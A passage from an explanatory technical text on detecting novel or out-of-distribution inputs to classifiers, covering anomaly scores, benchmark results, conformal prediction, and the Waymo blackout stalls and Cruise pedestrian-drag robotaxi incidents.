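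An isolation forest, the detector in the letter test, uses random cuts. It picks a feature at random, splits the training data at a random value of that feature, and continues until every example is alone. An unusual input takes few cuts to isolate, while one in a crowd takes many. If $\bar d(x)$ is the average number of cuts over many such trees and $c$ is the number expected in a random tree, the score is

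$$A(x) = 2^{-\bar d(x)/c}.$$

An input that takes the expected number of cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes a quarter as many scores 0.84.

Reconstruction error relies instead on the network failing at a second task, copying its input. An autoencoder compresses an image with an encoder $E$ and rebuilds it with a decoder $G$, and the score is the difference between the original and the copy, $\lVert x - G(E(x)) \rVert$. In 1992, Dean Pomerleau used this idea in NavLab, a self-driving van. Its network predicted a steering angle and also reproduced the camera image, and a poor copy was a reason to distrust the steering. The compression has to be tight enough to keep the network from learning to copy arbitrary images, and Dietterich says very few people can get this to work.

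Two more scores need only the classifier. One is $1 - \max_k p(y=k\mid x)$, based on the maximum softmax probability, and the other is $-\max_k \ell_k$, based on the maximum logit. They differ because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. An image with logits of 12, 8 and 8 and an image with logits of 5, 1 and 1 both get a top probability of 96 per cent, but the second gets a higher anomaly score from the maximum logit.

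Garrepalli compared six anomaly scores on CIFAR-100, using a network trained on 80 of the 100 categories and treating the other 20 as novel. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random novel image gets a higher anomaly score than a random known one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Anomaly score on CIFAR-100 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.717 |
| Entropy (how evenly the probabilities are spread) | 0.681 |
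| Maximum softmax probability | 0.675 |
| Maximum probability when each category gets its own yes-or-no probability | 0.628 |
| Isolation forest on the network's internal features | 0.510 |
| LOF on the network's internal features | 0.441 |

The fourth result is odd because the function that turns a logit into a yes-or-no probability preserves order, so this score should rank the images exactly as the maximum logit does. Rounding may explain the gap, since a computer stores the probability for any very large logit as exactly 1.

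Isolation forests and nearest-neighbour distances were the best methods in a study Dietterich describes, which covered nearly 12,000 benchmark datasets with hand-made features. But the isolation forest and local outlier factor (LOF) did no better than guessing on a neural network's internal features. Training moves the images of each known category away from the centre of the feature space into a cluster. Nothing moves the novel images outwards, so they are not outliers in this space. Most stay near the centre, and some land inside the known clusters.

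Garrepalli also estimated how much a better score could achieve by training a detector on labelled images of the novel categories, which a real designer would not have. This detector reached 0.789 with the same internal features and 0.809 with features from a network trained on all 100 categories. A better score could therefore have closed only part of the gap.

### Missing the familiar, not seeing the new

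In 2022, Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain the relative success of the maximum logit. A network learns to detect features that help it recognise its known categories, and each logit is a weighted sum of these features. A novel object activates fewer of them, so its highest logit is lower. If a network was trained without images of elephants, an elephant gets a lower score because its head fails to activate the features of familiar animals, not because the network detects the trunk and tusks as new.

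The hypothesis implies specific mistakes. A network trained to recognise elephants would still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant, because all the familiar features are present and the wings don't affect the elephant logit. A familiar object that is partly hidden may be mistaken for a novel one. If a picture shows a dog beside an unknown animal, the dog keeps the maximum logit high and the gate accepts the picture.

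To test the hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer used photographs that came with an outline of each object. They trained a network on eight categories, including birds, boats and dogs, and held back seven others, including cats and buses. They then blurred the object in each known image, left the background sharp, and recorded how each feature changed. If blurring the object weakened a feature, the feature must have been responding to something on the object.

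Next, they calculated how much each feature contributed to the maximum logit in 857 images of novel categories. Nearly all the variation in the logit came from features that respond to a familiar pattern and count in favour of a category. In the most novel-looking image, weak activation of these features lowered the logit by 6.2 compared with a typical known image, while all other features together lowered it by 1.3.

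Blurring also made familiar objects look novel. The AUROC for separating known from novel categories fell from 0.67 with sharp images to 0.54 when only the known objects were blurred.

These results come from one network, which was not very good at detecting novelty even with sharp images. But the problem with the winged elephant is not specific to that network. Even if a network had a feature for wings, that feature would help flag the image as novel only if it lowered the elephant logit, and training on ordinary elephants does little to make it do so. Dietterich concludes that detecting an unfamiliar addition requires distances or a model of how all the features occur together, but distance-based scores are the ones that failed on CIFAR-100.

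### Better classifiers detect novelty better

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that networks that classified known categories more accurately were also better at detecting novel ones. On small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC, a measure of detection performance, was 0.95. Among networks of many designs trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for novel categories similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

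Vaze and colleagues used this finding to improve an ordinary classifier. They trained it for longer, altered the training images in more ways, slightly softened the labels and used the maximum logit as the score. AUROC rose from 0.677 to 0.936 on CIFAR-10, with six known categories and four novel ones, and from 0.577 to 0.830 on TinyImageNet, with 20 known categories and 180 novel ones. Most of the gain came from the training, since scoring the improved networks by maximum softmax probability already gave 0.901 and 0.827. When they made the same improvements to the leading specialised method, its average AUROC was almost identical to that of the ordinary classifier.

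The CIFAR-10 result is even higher than the 0.905 that Garrepalli's detector reached with labelled novel images on the same kind of split. The 0.905 was an upper limit for one network's features, and better training can evidently produce better features.

This is compatible with the familiarity hypothesis. A more accurate classifier probably relies on more specific features, which a novel object is less likely to share. Dietterich and Guyer found a similar benefit from broader training. They treated ten categories of CIFAR-100 as known and ten as novel. When they added the other 80 to the training data, AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score still used only the logits of the ten known categories.

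Accuracy helps less when a novel class closely resembles a known one. In a test on bird species, Vaze and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.883 for novel species that looked unlike the known ones and 0.793 for those that looked more like them. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for when a classifier confidently mistakes a novel category for a similar known one.

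### From stream insects to moths

Insects include many such lookalikes. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang et al., 2025) tested 38 detection methods on moths and found that simple scores computed from an ordinary classifier were still hard to beat. In its Central American data, the classifier is trained to recognise 636 species.

*CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved on those results by also training on images of other moth species, which the benchmark supplies for this purpose. The method matches each extra species with the known species it most resembles and learns a boundary between them, instead of treating everything unknown as one group. It reached an AUROC of 0.958 for unfamiliar moths from the region, 0.987 for moths from Australia and 0.991 for creatures other than moths. For the local moths, training on known species alone gave 0.929, and a basic method of training on the extra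 species as well gave 0.949. About two-thirds of the improvement on local moths came from adding the broader data in the simplest way.

A general-purpose model might make a special detector unnecessary. *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models that accept images and text to identify insects, and to answer "Unknown" when unsure. The models withheld a species name for between 55 and 88 per cent of the images of rare or possibly undescribed insects. But Claude 3 Opus, one of three models that shared the top score, also failed to name a species for any of the known insects. GPT-4.1 offered a name for 61 per cent of the known insects, but abstained on only 55 per cent of the novel ones, and its score for naming the correct species was zero. Much stronger models have appeared since, but the test still shows that a high abstention rate on novel inputs is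 hard to interpret without the rate on known ones.

### When novelties are rare

A kicknet may bring up nearly as many novel objects as known ones. In most other applications, novelties are much rarer, so a larger share of a detector's alarms are false. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of novelties with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are novel and the detector catches 95 of them. It also rejects 5 per cent of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, which is 4,995. A person checking the alarms would therefore find more than 50 false ones for each real novelty.

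| Share of inputs that are novel | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 53 |

The detector is the same in every row. AUROC does not reflect the difference between rows, because it compares one novel input with one ordinary input, however rare novel inputs are. When 1 in 1,000 inputs is novel, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent to raise as many true alarms as false ones.

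The moth data include a realistic case, 197 images that Chen and colleagues collected on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. They show 133 species absent from the training data, dozens of them probably new to science. The method of Tan and colleagues separates these images from the benchmark's 18,163 test images of known species with an AUROC of 0.961. When it is set to catch 95 per cent of the Panama images, it also rejects 16.1 per cent of the known ones, which means about 2,900 false alarms for 187 correct rejections.

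Whether this is good enough depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A biologist looking for new species would find one in every 93 images by searching at random, but one in every 17 by searching only the rejected images, which saves a great deal of work. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable if only one alarm in 17 were real.

Rarity also makes it harder to choose the threshold. Dietterich's group developed a way to estimate how many novelties a threshold will catch, using unlabelled inputs from deployment. Let $\alpha$ be the share of these inputs that are novel, and let $F_0$, $F_m$ and $F_a$ be the shares of known, mixed and novel inputs that score below a given value. Then

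$$F_a = \frac{F_m - (1-\alpha)F_0}{\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is known, the designer can calculate $F_a$ from measurements of $F_0$ and $F_m$, without any labelled novelties. But the calculation divides by $\alpha$, so a small $\alpha$ magnifies any measurement error. The number of examples needed for the group's guarantee is proportional to $((2-\alpha)/\alpha)^2$, so it is about 11,000 times larger when 1 input in 1,000 is novel than when 1 in 10 is.

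### Waiting for more evidence

Detection is easier if the system can wait for more inputs before it decides. Change-point detection, which engineers and statisticians have studied since the 1950s, looks for a moment when the distribution of inputs shifts. A standard version uses a statistical test to check whether the latest $k$ inputs and the $k$ before them could come from the same distribution.

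Comparing averages can reveal changes too small to detect in a single image. For example, dirt on a camera lens might raise the average anomaly score by 0.3 standard deviations, which is less than the normal variation among clean images. With $k = 200$, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of only 0.1 standard deviations, so the rise is three times the standard error and unlikely to be chance.

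Dietterich points out that the method detects a change only after a lag of $k$ inputs. It is also of little use against isolated novelties. If 1 input in 1,000 is novel, a group of 200 usually contains none. The method can miss a slow drift too, because neighbouring groups differ very little, although comparing the latest inputs with the original training data would help.

In the stream survey, change-point detection could show that this year's samples differ from last year's, but the biologists would still need to know which specimens to leave out of the count. A car's camera that takes 30 images a second needs about seven seconds to collect 200, which is soon enough to discover a dirty lens but too late for an unfamiliar vehicle pulling out ahead.

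## Why outlier detectors miss, and what can be guaranteed instead

A system that has to judge a single input can't wait for more evidence, and the detectors in the insect studies often misjudged single inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores won't prevent these errors. Most scores come from a classifier trained only to tell the known categories apart. They can indicate that the classifier's features for an input are unusual, or that the classifier is unsure which known label fits. Neither means that the input came from outside the training distribution.

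### Unusual features and uncertain labels

A common feature-based score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of the nearest known category, adjusted for how much the training data vary in each direction. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy, then showed it dogs. Features that separate cats from vehicles, such as fur, fit dogs just as well, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The score's AUROC for detecting the dogs was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

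Li and colleagues tested how common this is using four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of outliers: ImageNet-OOD (photographs from other categories), iNaturalist (plants and animals) and Textures (surface patterns). For each combination they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that, like the detector in Garrepalli's study, learned from labelled examples of both normal and outlying features. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder outliers from normal images. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear detector might separate the same features better.

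Many features also don't help to detect a given set of outliers. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in the feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. A designer can't select these directions in advance, because they depend on the outliers. For one network, keeping only the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist.

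Scores based on uncertainty have a different weakness. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, such as a keyboard beside a computer mouse, so more than one label is right and the network divides its probability between them. Uncertainty scores separated these ordinary images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the networks were as confident about photographs of striped surfaces, which are outliers, as about normal images, and every uncertainty score did about as well as guessing.

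A second measure is the share of outliers that a detector accepts when the designer sets its threshold to accept 95 per cent of known images. Across 14 networks and the three outlier sets, the detector based on maximum softmax probability accepted 66.5 per cent of outliers on average.

| Outliers accepted (%) | ImageNet-OOD, maximum softmax probability | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, maximum softmax probability | Textures, maximum logit |
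|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 54.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a much larger network with web-scale training | 56.2 | 44.8 | 48.0 | 34.4 |

### Attempts at a repair

Larger networks and more data clearly help. But on ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error was still above 5 per cent for the largest DINOv2 network, and the best of six practical scores did considerably worse than the oracle. Some networks did much better than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest, but they had already trained on the supposedly new categories, because their earlier training included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come.

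Outlier exposure adds images from other categories to the training data and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known labels for those images. Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using images from 597 other categories. Detection improved on most sets of new categories, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the added photographs. The method also reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered or newly collected images of the known categories. The network had learned to give low-confidence predictions for a wide range of images, including some it could otherwise have classified correctly.

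A related approach gives the classifier an extra label for "anything else". In a small test, the known categories were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples for the extra label were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra label, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Some engineers train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning that an input is an outlier. But this disagreement comes from a shortage of training data. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, the ideal version of the method would settle on a single set of parameters, so there would be no disagreement about any input, even an airplane. Li and colleagues ran an experiment with a Bayesian last layer and found that detection got worse as they added normal training data.

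Generative models seem more promising because they estimate $p(x)$, the probability of the input itself, but an input can be improbable without being an outlier. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, with the dogs split evenly among 1,000 breeds and the cats among 10. A model of the breeds would give each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so every dog would look more like an outlier than any cat.

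Detection depends on the ratio $p(x\mid\text{outlier})/p(x)$, but the numerator is unknown. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal data centred on 0 and outliers centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data gives −2 and 2 the same outlier score, although 2 is far more likely to be an outlier. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives larger numbers higher outlier scores and reaches about 0.92, the best possible. Modelling the data well also conflicted with detecting outliers in images. When Li and colleagues deliberately worsened a statistical model of ImageNet features, its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A diffusion model, the type used in many image generators, failed badly on Textures because it could accurately reconstruct patterns it had never been trained on.

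They conclude that using such classifiers to detect outliers is "fundamentally flawed". Their experiments show that no repair works for every kind of outlier, but are weaker evidence against a detector built for a known purpose, where the designer can collect outliers much like those that will appear in use. For example, extra moth species improved the detection of unfamiliar moths.

### When detection can be learned

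Learnability theory separates the difficulty of outlier detection itself from the faults of particular outlier scores. Fang and colleagues call outlier detection learnable if some algorithm, given only normal data, approaches the lowest possible error as the amount of data grows. The same algorithm must do so for every pair of normal and outlying distributions that the designer considers possible.

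Overlap makes this impossible in general, because if the same input can come from either distribution, normal data contain no information about how often it comes from the outlier distribution. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that ruling out overlap makes it possible only if there are finitely many possible inputs. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice.

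Garov and Chaudhuri describe a cautious rule that accepts an input only if no outlier distribution the designer considers possible could have produced it. Suppose outliers always lie more than a distance $\tau$ from the region of normal data. Every input within $\tau$ of a training example must then be normal, and the rule accepts exactly those inputs, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector with threshold $\tau$. It never misses an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the normal region.

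Without a minimum distance, an outlier could lie between any two training examples, however close, and the rule would have to reject almost everything. Other assumptions can replace the minimum distance.

| What the designer can assume | Can a detector learn the task? | Is there a fixed amount of data that is always enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data and outliers never overlap | Not in general | No |
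| A minimum distance also separates them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the density of normal data or of outliers changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex, meaning it has no holes or dents | Not with two or more features | No |
| As in the previous row, and the normal data have a density, so they don't pile up on single points or thin surfaces | Yes | No, even if the region has a limited size |

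These conditions must hold in whatever space the detector uses. Photographs of cats and dogs hardly overlap, but their features overlapped in the network for airplanes, cats and trucks, so a distance measured on those features could not separate them. A designer can avoid this problem by choosing richer features, but cannot confirm from the normal data that they are rich enough to reveal the next outlier.

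### Finding outliers and finding errors

Safety usually depends on avoiding wrong answers, and outliers are only one source of them. A classifier can mislabel a blurred cat as a dog even though it was trained on both categories. A classifier trained only on photographs can also label a cartoon cat correctly, in which case rejecting the cartoon as an outlier would discard a correct answer. Every available label is wrong only when the input belongs to a novel category.

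This distinction matters for Li and colleagues' experiment with a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model accepted at least 95 per cent of examples from SNLI, a dataset outside its training data, which they count as a failure of detection. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have answered many of those examples correctly.

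A score that is better at detecting novel categories can be worse at detecting wrong predictions. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how well standard scores separate correct from incorrect predictions about actions in videos. The maximum logit had been better than the maximum softmax probability for novel categories in the CIFAR-100 comparison, but on Kinetics-600 its AUROC was 0.813, compared with 0.873 for the softmax probability. The softmax probability also did better on two of the other three datasets, and the two scores were almost equal on the third.

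A small gap between the two highest logits suggests the network may choose the wrong known label, and only the softmax score reflects this gap. For example, if the two logits are 12 and 11.9, the top probability is at most about 52 per cent, but the maximum logit is still high. Outlier exposure doesn't help detect errors either. Liu and colleagues explain that it compresses the network's confidence on normal inputs, which makes correct and incorrect answers harder to tell apart.

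### What newer detectors can do

Outlier detection has had much better results with models trained on both images and text. Many of these results use OpenOOD, a benchmark that *What Remains OOD?* (2026) describes as bringing different detection settings and methods into one standard comparison. When ImageNet is the normal data, researchers usually distinguish far outliers, such as textures, from near outliers, whose categories resemble ImageNet's. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) adds a harder test that treats one small set of ImageNet categories as normal and another as outliers.

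A method called NegLabel uses CLIP's ability to match images with text to supply the missing "anything else". It selects a large number of words unrelated to the known categories. If $s_i$ is the similarity between the image and known label $i$, $t_j$ is its similarity to unrelated word $j$, and $T$ is a constant, the score for being normal is

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/T} + \sum_j e^{t_j/T}}.$$

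An image that matches the unrelated words better than the known labels gets a low score, and the detector rejects it. The designer needs no images of outliers.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, found that a word can be far from every label when compared as text, yet close to a normal image. One photograph of a triceratops matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matched "triceratops". Their method, InterNeg, therefore chooses words by their distance from images of the known categories. During use, it also turns images it confidently rejects into more unrelated "words".

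Xu and colleagues compare methods on four sets of far outliers, including Textures and iNaturalist. At the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of normal images, the maximum softmax probability accepts an average of 69.6 per cent of these outliers, and its AUROC is 0.816. SUPREME, a CLIP-based method that requires additional training, accepts 20.3 per cent, and its AUROC is 0.955. InterNeg needs no additional training, and Xu and colleagues report that it reduces the accepted share by 3.47 per cent compared with existing methods. On a benchmark of near outliers, which they call more challenging, it reduces the share by 2.09 per cent and raises the AUROC by 5.50 per cent.

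These results partly answer Li and colleagues, who mainly criticised classifiers trained only on the known categories. InterNeg avoids that restriction because CLIP has already learned about many other things. It may still have trouble with an object as new as the Onewheel once was. Learning from rejected images may also help less in practice than on a benchmark, because a system that rarely encounters outliers has few to learn from.

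Broad training does not replace specialised knowledge either. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, tested three CLIP-based detectors on a task involving almonds and found that they generally did worse than specialised methods.

Which detector works best depends partly on the task and the type of network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained in several ways. Simple probability scores were best at finding the network's errors on normal images. For convolutional networks, the older of the two architectures tested, logit-based scores were strongest on near outliers, and scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive on farther ones. For vision transformers, the best scores mostly measured how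 poorly the main directions of the training features reconstruct an input.

They then tried to predict which detectors would work well for a network using only its training features, mainly how tightly each category clusters and how well the clusters line up with the final layer. They used a rule fitted to one convolutional architecture to shortlist detectors for another. Compared with always using the best single detector, the shortlist cut the gap to the best possible choice by 55 to 80 per cent, but on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned vision transformers it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same length. They also cite a test of 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks that shared an architecture but were trained differently, in which no detector was best throughout. This fits Fang and colleagues' advice not to expect a universal detector.

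### A guarantee from ten examples

Conformal prediction lists enough labels to include the correct one with a chosen probability, instead of trying to decide whether an input is foreign. In the standard version, split conformal prediction, the designer sets aside labelled examples that the classifier never saw in training. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores each of these examples by 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so a high score means that the classifier did badly.

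Suppose an insect classifier has ten such calibration examples, here in order of their scores.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The designer wants the list to include the correct label at least 80 per cent of the time.

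1. Multiply the target by the number of calibration examples plus one, which gives $0.8 \times 11 = 8.8$, and round up to 9.
2. Take the ninth-lowest score, 0.60, as the threshold.
3. For a new image, list every label with a score of at most 0.60, which means a probability of at least 0.40.

If the classifier gives a new specimen a 0.55 probability of being a mayfly, 0.42 of being a stonefly and 0.03 of being a caddisfly, the list contains mayfly and stonefly. A system could act when the list has exactly one label and abstain otherwise.

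The guarantee comes from symmetry. If the new specimen and the ten calibration specimens come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest nine is $9/11$, or about 82 per cent. This holds however poor the classifier is, although a poor one will produce long lists. For a target of 95 per cent, the first step gives 10.45, which rounds up to 11. There are only ten calibration scores, so the method has to list every label.

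The 80 per cent coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. A set of ten may happen to contain only easy specimens, which makes the threshold too low. Only about 62 per cent of ten-example sets give coverage of 80 per cent or more. Long and colleagues found the same problem with 1,000 calibration images from ImageNet and a target of 90 per cent. Average coverage was 90.1 per cent, but only 54.7 per cent of calibration sets reached the target. Choosing a slightly higher rank raised that share to 90.4 per cent and lengthened the average list from 1.8 labels to 2.0.

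Coverage is also an average over inputs. Lists that contain the right label for 90 per cent of all specimens may contain it much less often for a rare species. No list can contain the right label for a twig or an unknown insect. If 5 per cent of inputs belong to novel categories and the lists contain the right label for 90 per cent of the rest, overall coverage is 85.5 per cent.

### When the calibration data are out of date

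The symmetry argument fails when conditions change. If the water becomes murky and photographs of insects are less clear, the classifier will usually give the correct label a lower probability, so new scores will tend to be higher than the old ones. If half of the new scores exceed 0.60, coverage falls to 50 per cent, and this drop can't be seen directly in the lists.

Long and colleagues calibrated on clear ImageNet photographs, with a coverage target of 90 per cent, and tested on artificially damaged ones. Under random noise, coverage fell from 87 per cent at the mildest of five levels to 50 per cent at the most severe.

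One way to restore the guarantee is to allow the distribution of scores to change within an uncertainty set, as in robust optimisation. Every score may rise by up to $\eta$, and a fraction $\rho$ of them may change by any amount. The designer can offset the first change by adding $\eta$ to the threshold and the second by choosing a higher rank.

In the insect example, let $\rho = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$. The designer uses the tenth score, 0.85, instead of the ninth and adds 0.05 to get a threshold of 0.90. Before the shift, the tenth score covers $10/11$ of new specimens on average, or 91 per cent. The adversary can reduce this by at most 10 percentage points, so coverage stays above 80 per cent. In exchange, the list now includes every label with a probability of at least 0.10, whereas the cutoff was previously 0.40.

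ImageNet showed a similar kind of trade-off. The results below are for the mildest level of motion blur. The three robust methods allow for the same shift, with $\eta = 0.002$ and $\rho = 0.02$. The last two also correct for unlucky calibration sets, one by choosing a higher rank and the other by adding a fixed margin of the kind used in DRO.

| Method | Average coverage (%) | Calibration sets with at least 90% coverage (%) | Median number of labels listed | Calibration sets that led to all 1,000 labels being listed (%) |
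|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split conformal prediction | 87.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Robust on average | 90.7 | 74.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Robust for most calibration sets, higher rank | 96.0 | 100 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Robust for most calibration sets, DRO margin | 96.7 | 98.0 | 10.7 | 34 |

A list of seven labels out of 1,000 may help a person who checks the image, but it is little use to a machine that must act on one label. The DRO margin does badly here because scores cannot exceed 1 and the threshold is often already close to 1. If the margin raises the threshold above 1, every label qualifies.

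The comparison also favours the robust methods, because Long and colleagues chose $\eta$ and $\rho$ to make the second method in the table reach its target at the mildest level of damage. A designer would have to guess these values before the shift occurred. With the same values, all the methods did worse as the damage increased. The method that uses a higher rank kept its guarantee for noise, blur and fog only at the two mildest levels.

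Another of their tests predicts where a car will be in six seconds by assuming constant speed and direction. Conformal prediction draws a circle around the predicted position that should contain the true one 90 per cent of the time. Long and colleagues calibrated the circle on cars driving straight and tested it on cars that turned. The circle had a radius of 20.3 metres and contained only 66.9 per cent of the turning cars. The robust methods raised coverage to between 90.5 and 96.9 per cent, but needed a radius of 30 to 37 metres. At 37 metres, the circle has more than three times its original area and may cover much of an intersection.

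Moving from Boston to Singapore, by contrast, hardly changed the prediction errors. A designer who looked only at how different the two cities are could have allowed for a large shift and enlarged the circle unnecessarily. Long and colleagues leave open how to estimate the size of a shift from data. A simpler remedy for turning cars is to include turns in the calibration data, but the designer has to think of turns first.

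## What robotaxis do when they are unsure

A detector or a conformal list can signal that a prediction may be wrong, but the system still has to do something next. In the stream survey, a biologist can set a doubtful specimen aside until an expert has time to look at it. A robotaxi, a taxi with no driver, is usually in traffic when its software becomes unsure. It can stop, pull over, carry on slowly or ask a person for help, but any of these can do harm in the wrong place.

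### Dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Waymo had 829 robotaxis in the area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The company described what happened in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators (Waymo, 2026).

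Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every car stops and drivers take turns. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. In some cases, however, the software requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

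They also worked for the first few hours of this one. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, or about two per car. Some later reports wrongly described these stops as 1,500 stalled cars. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to fetch the car.

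*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents in the city's records involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters had to move another that was in their way at the substation where the power cut had begun. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., so suspending the service did not quickly clear the streets. The agency cautions that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

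### Why the requests piled up

For a single car, the confirmation check makes sense because a wrong decision to cross can cause a crash, while a short wait does little harm. But the wait is short only if an operator is free, and that depends on how many other cars are requesting checks.

Suppose each of the 829 cars has a 1 per cent chance of needing help at any given moment, for unrelated reasons such as a badly parked van. On average, about eight cars need help at once. The number exceeds 20 less than 0.02 per cent of the time, so 20 operators are nearly always enough. Now suppose a power cut raises the chance to 20 per cent for every car. About 166 cars need help at once, and most have to wait.

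These percentages are invented, but the real service also relied on few cars needing help at the same time. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

The waiting cars then made the streets harder to clear. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an operator might have had to free one car before another could move. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also suspects that robotaxi companies in general lack good ways to sort and assign requests when there are too many, which would lengthen the delays.

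Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power outages, so that they request confirmation less often. It also set up an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, a simple form of change-point detection. At a hearing in March 2026, the company described extra training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems. Waymo declined to say when it would have the capacity to respond faster, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

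The main change therefore reduces the number of human checks instead of adding people to make them. That seems reasonable for dark signals, since the cars crossed so many successfully, but it addresses only power cuts. After an earthquake, all the cars might be unsure about something else, such as debris on the road. If the mobile network also failed, their requests might not reach anyone.

### A pull-over with a person under the car

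The second incident happened on the evening of 2 October 2023, when a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), stopped, and then, without waiting for anyone, drove another 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

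The software had correctly tracked the woman for more than half a minute. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan became consistent with a collision between them, but the planner checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that braking at that instant would have narrowly avoided her, but that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, is more critical, pointing out that the car had accelerated the whole time she was crossing its lane and that it could have treated her getting stuck in the next lane as a warning.

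The harm that followed came from the car's standard response to a collision, which Exponent reconstructed:

1. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate the collision could see only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane.
2. The software concluded from this that the collision was on the side of the car, not at the front.
3. For a side collision, its rules called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.
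4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map led the software to reject the position.
5. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h).
6. The woman's body resisted the movement and a wheel slipped. The software registered a fault in the car's motion and brought it to a halt, 8.8 seconds after the impact.

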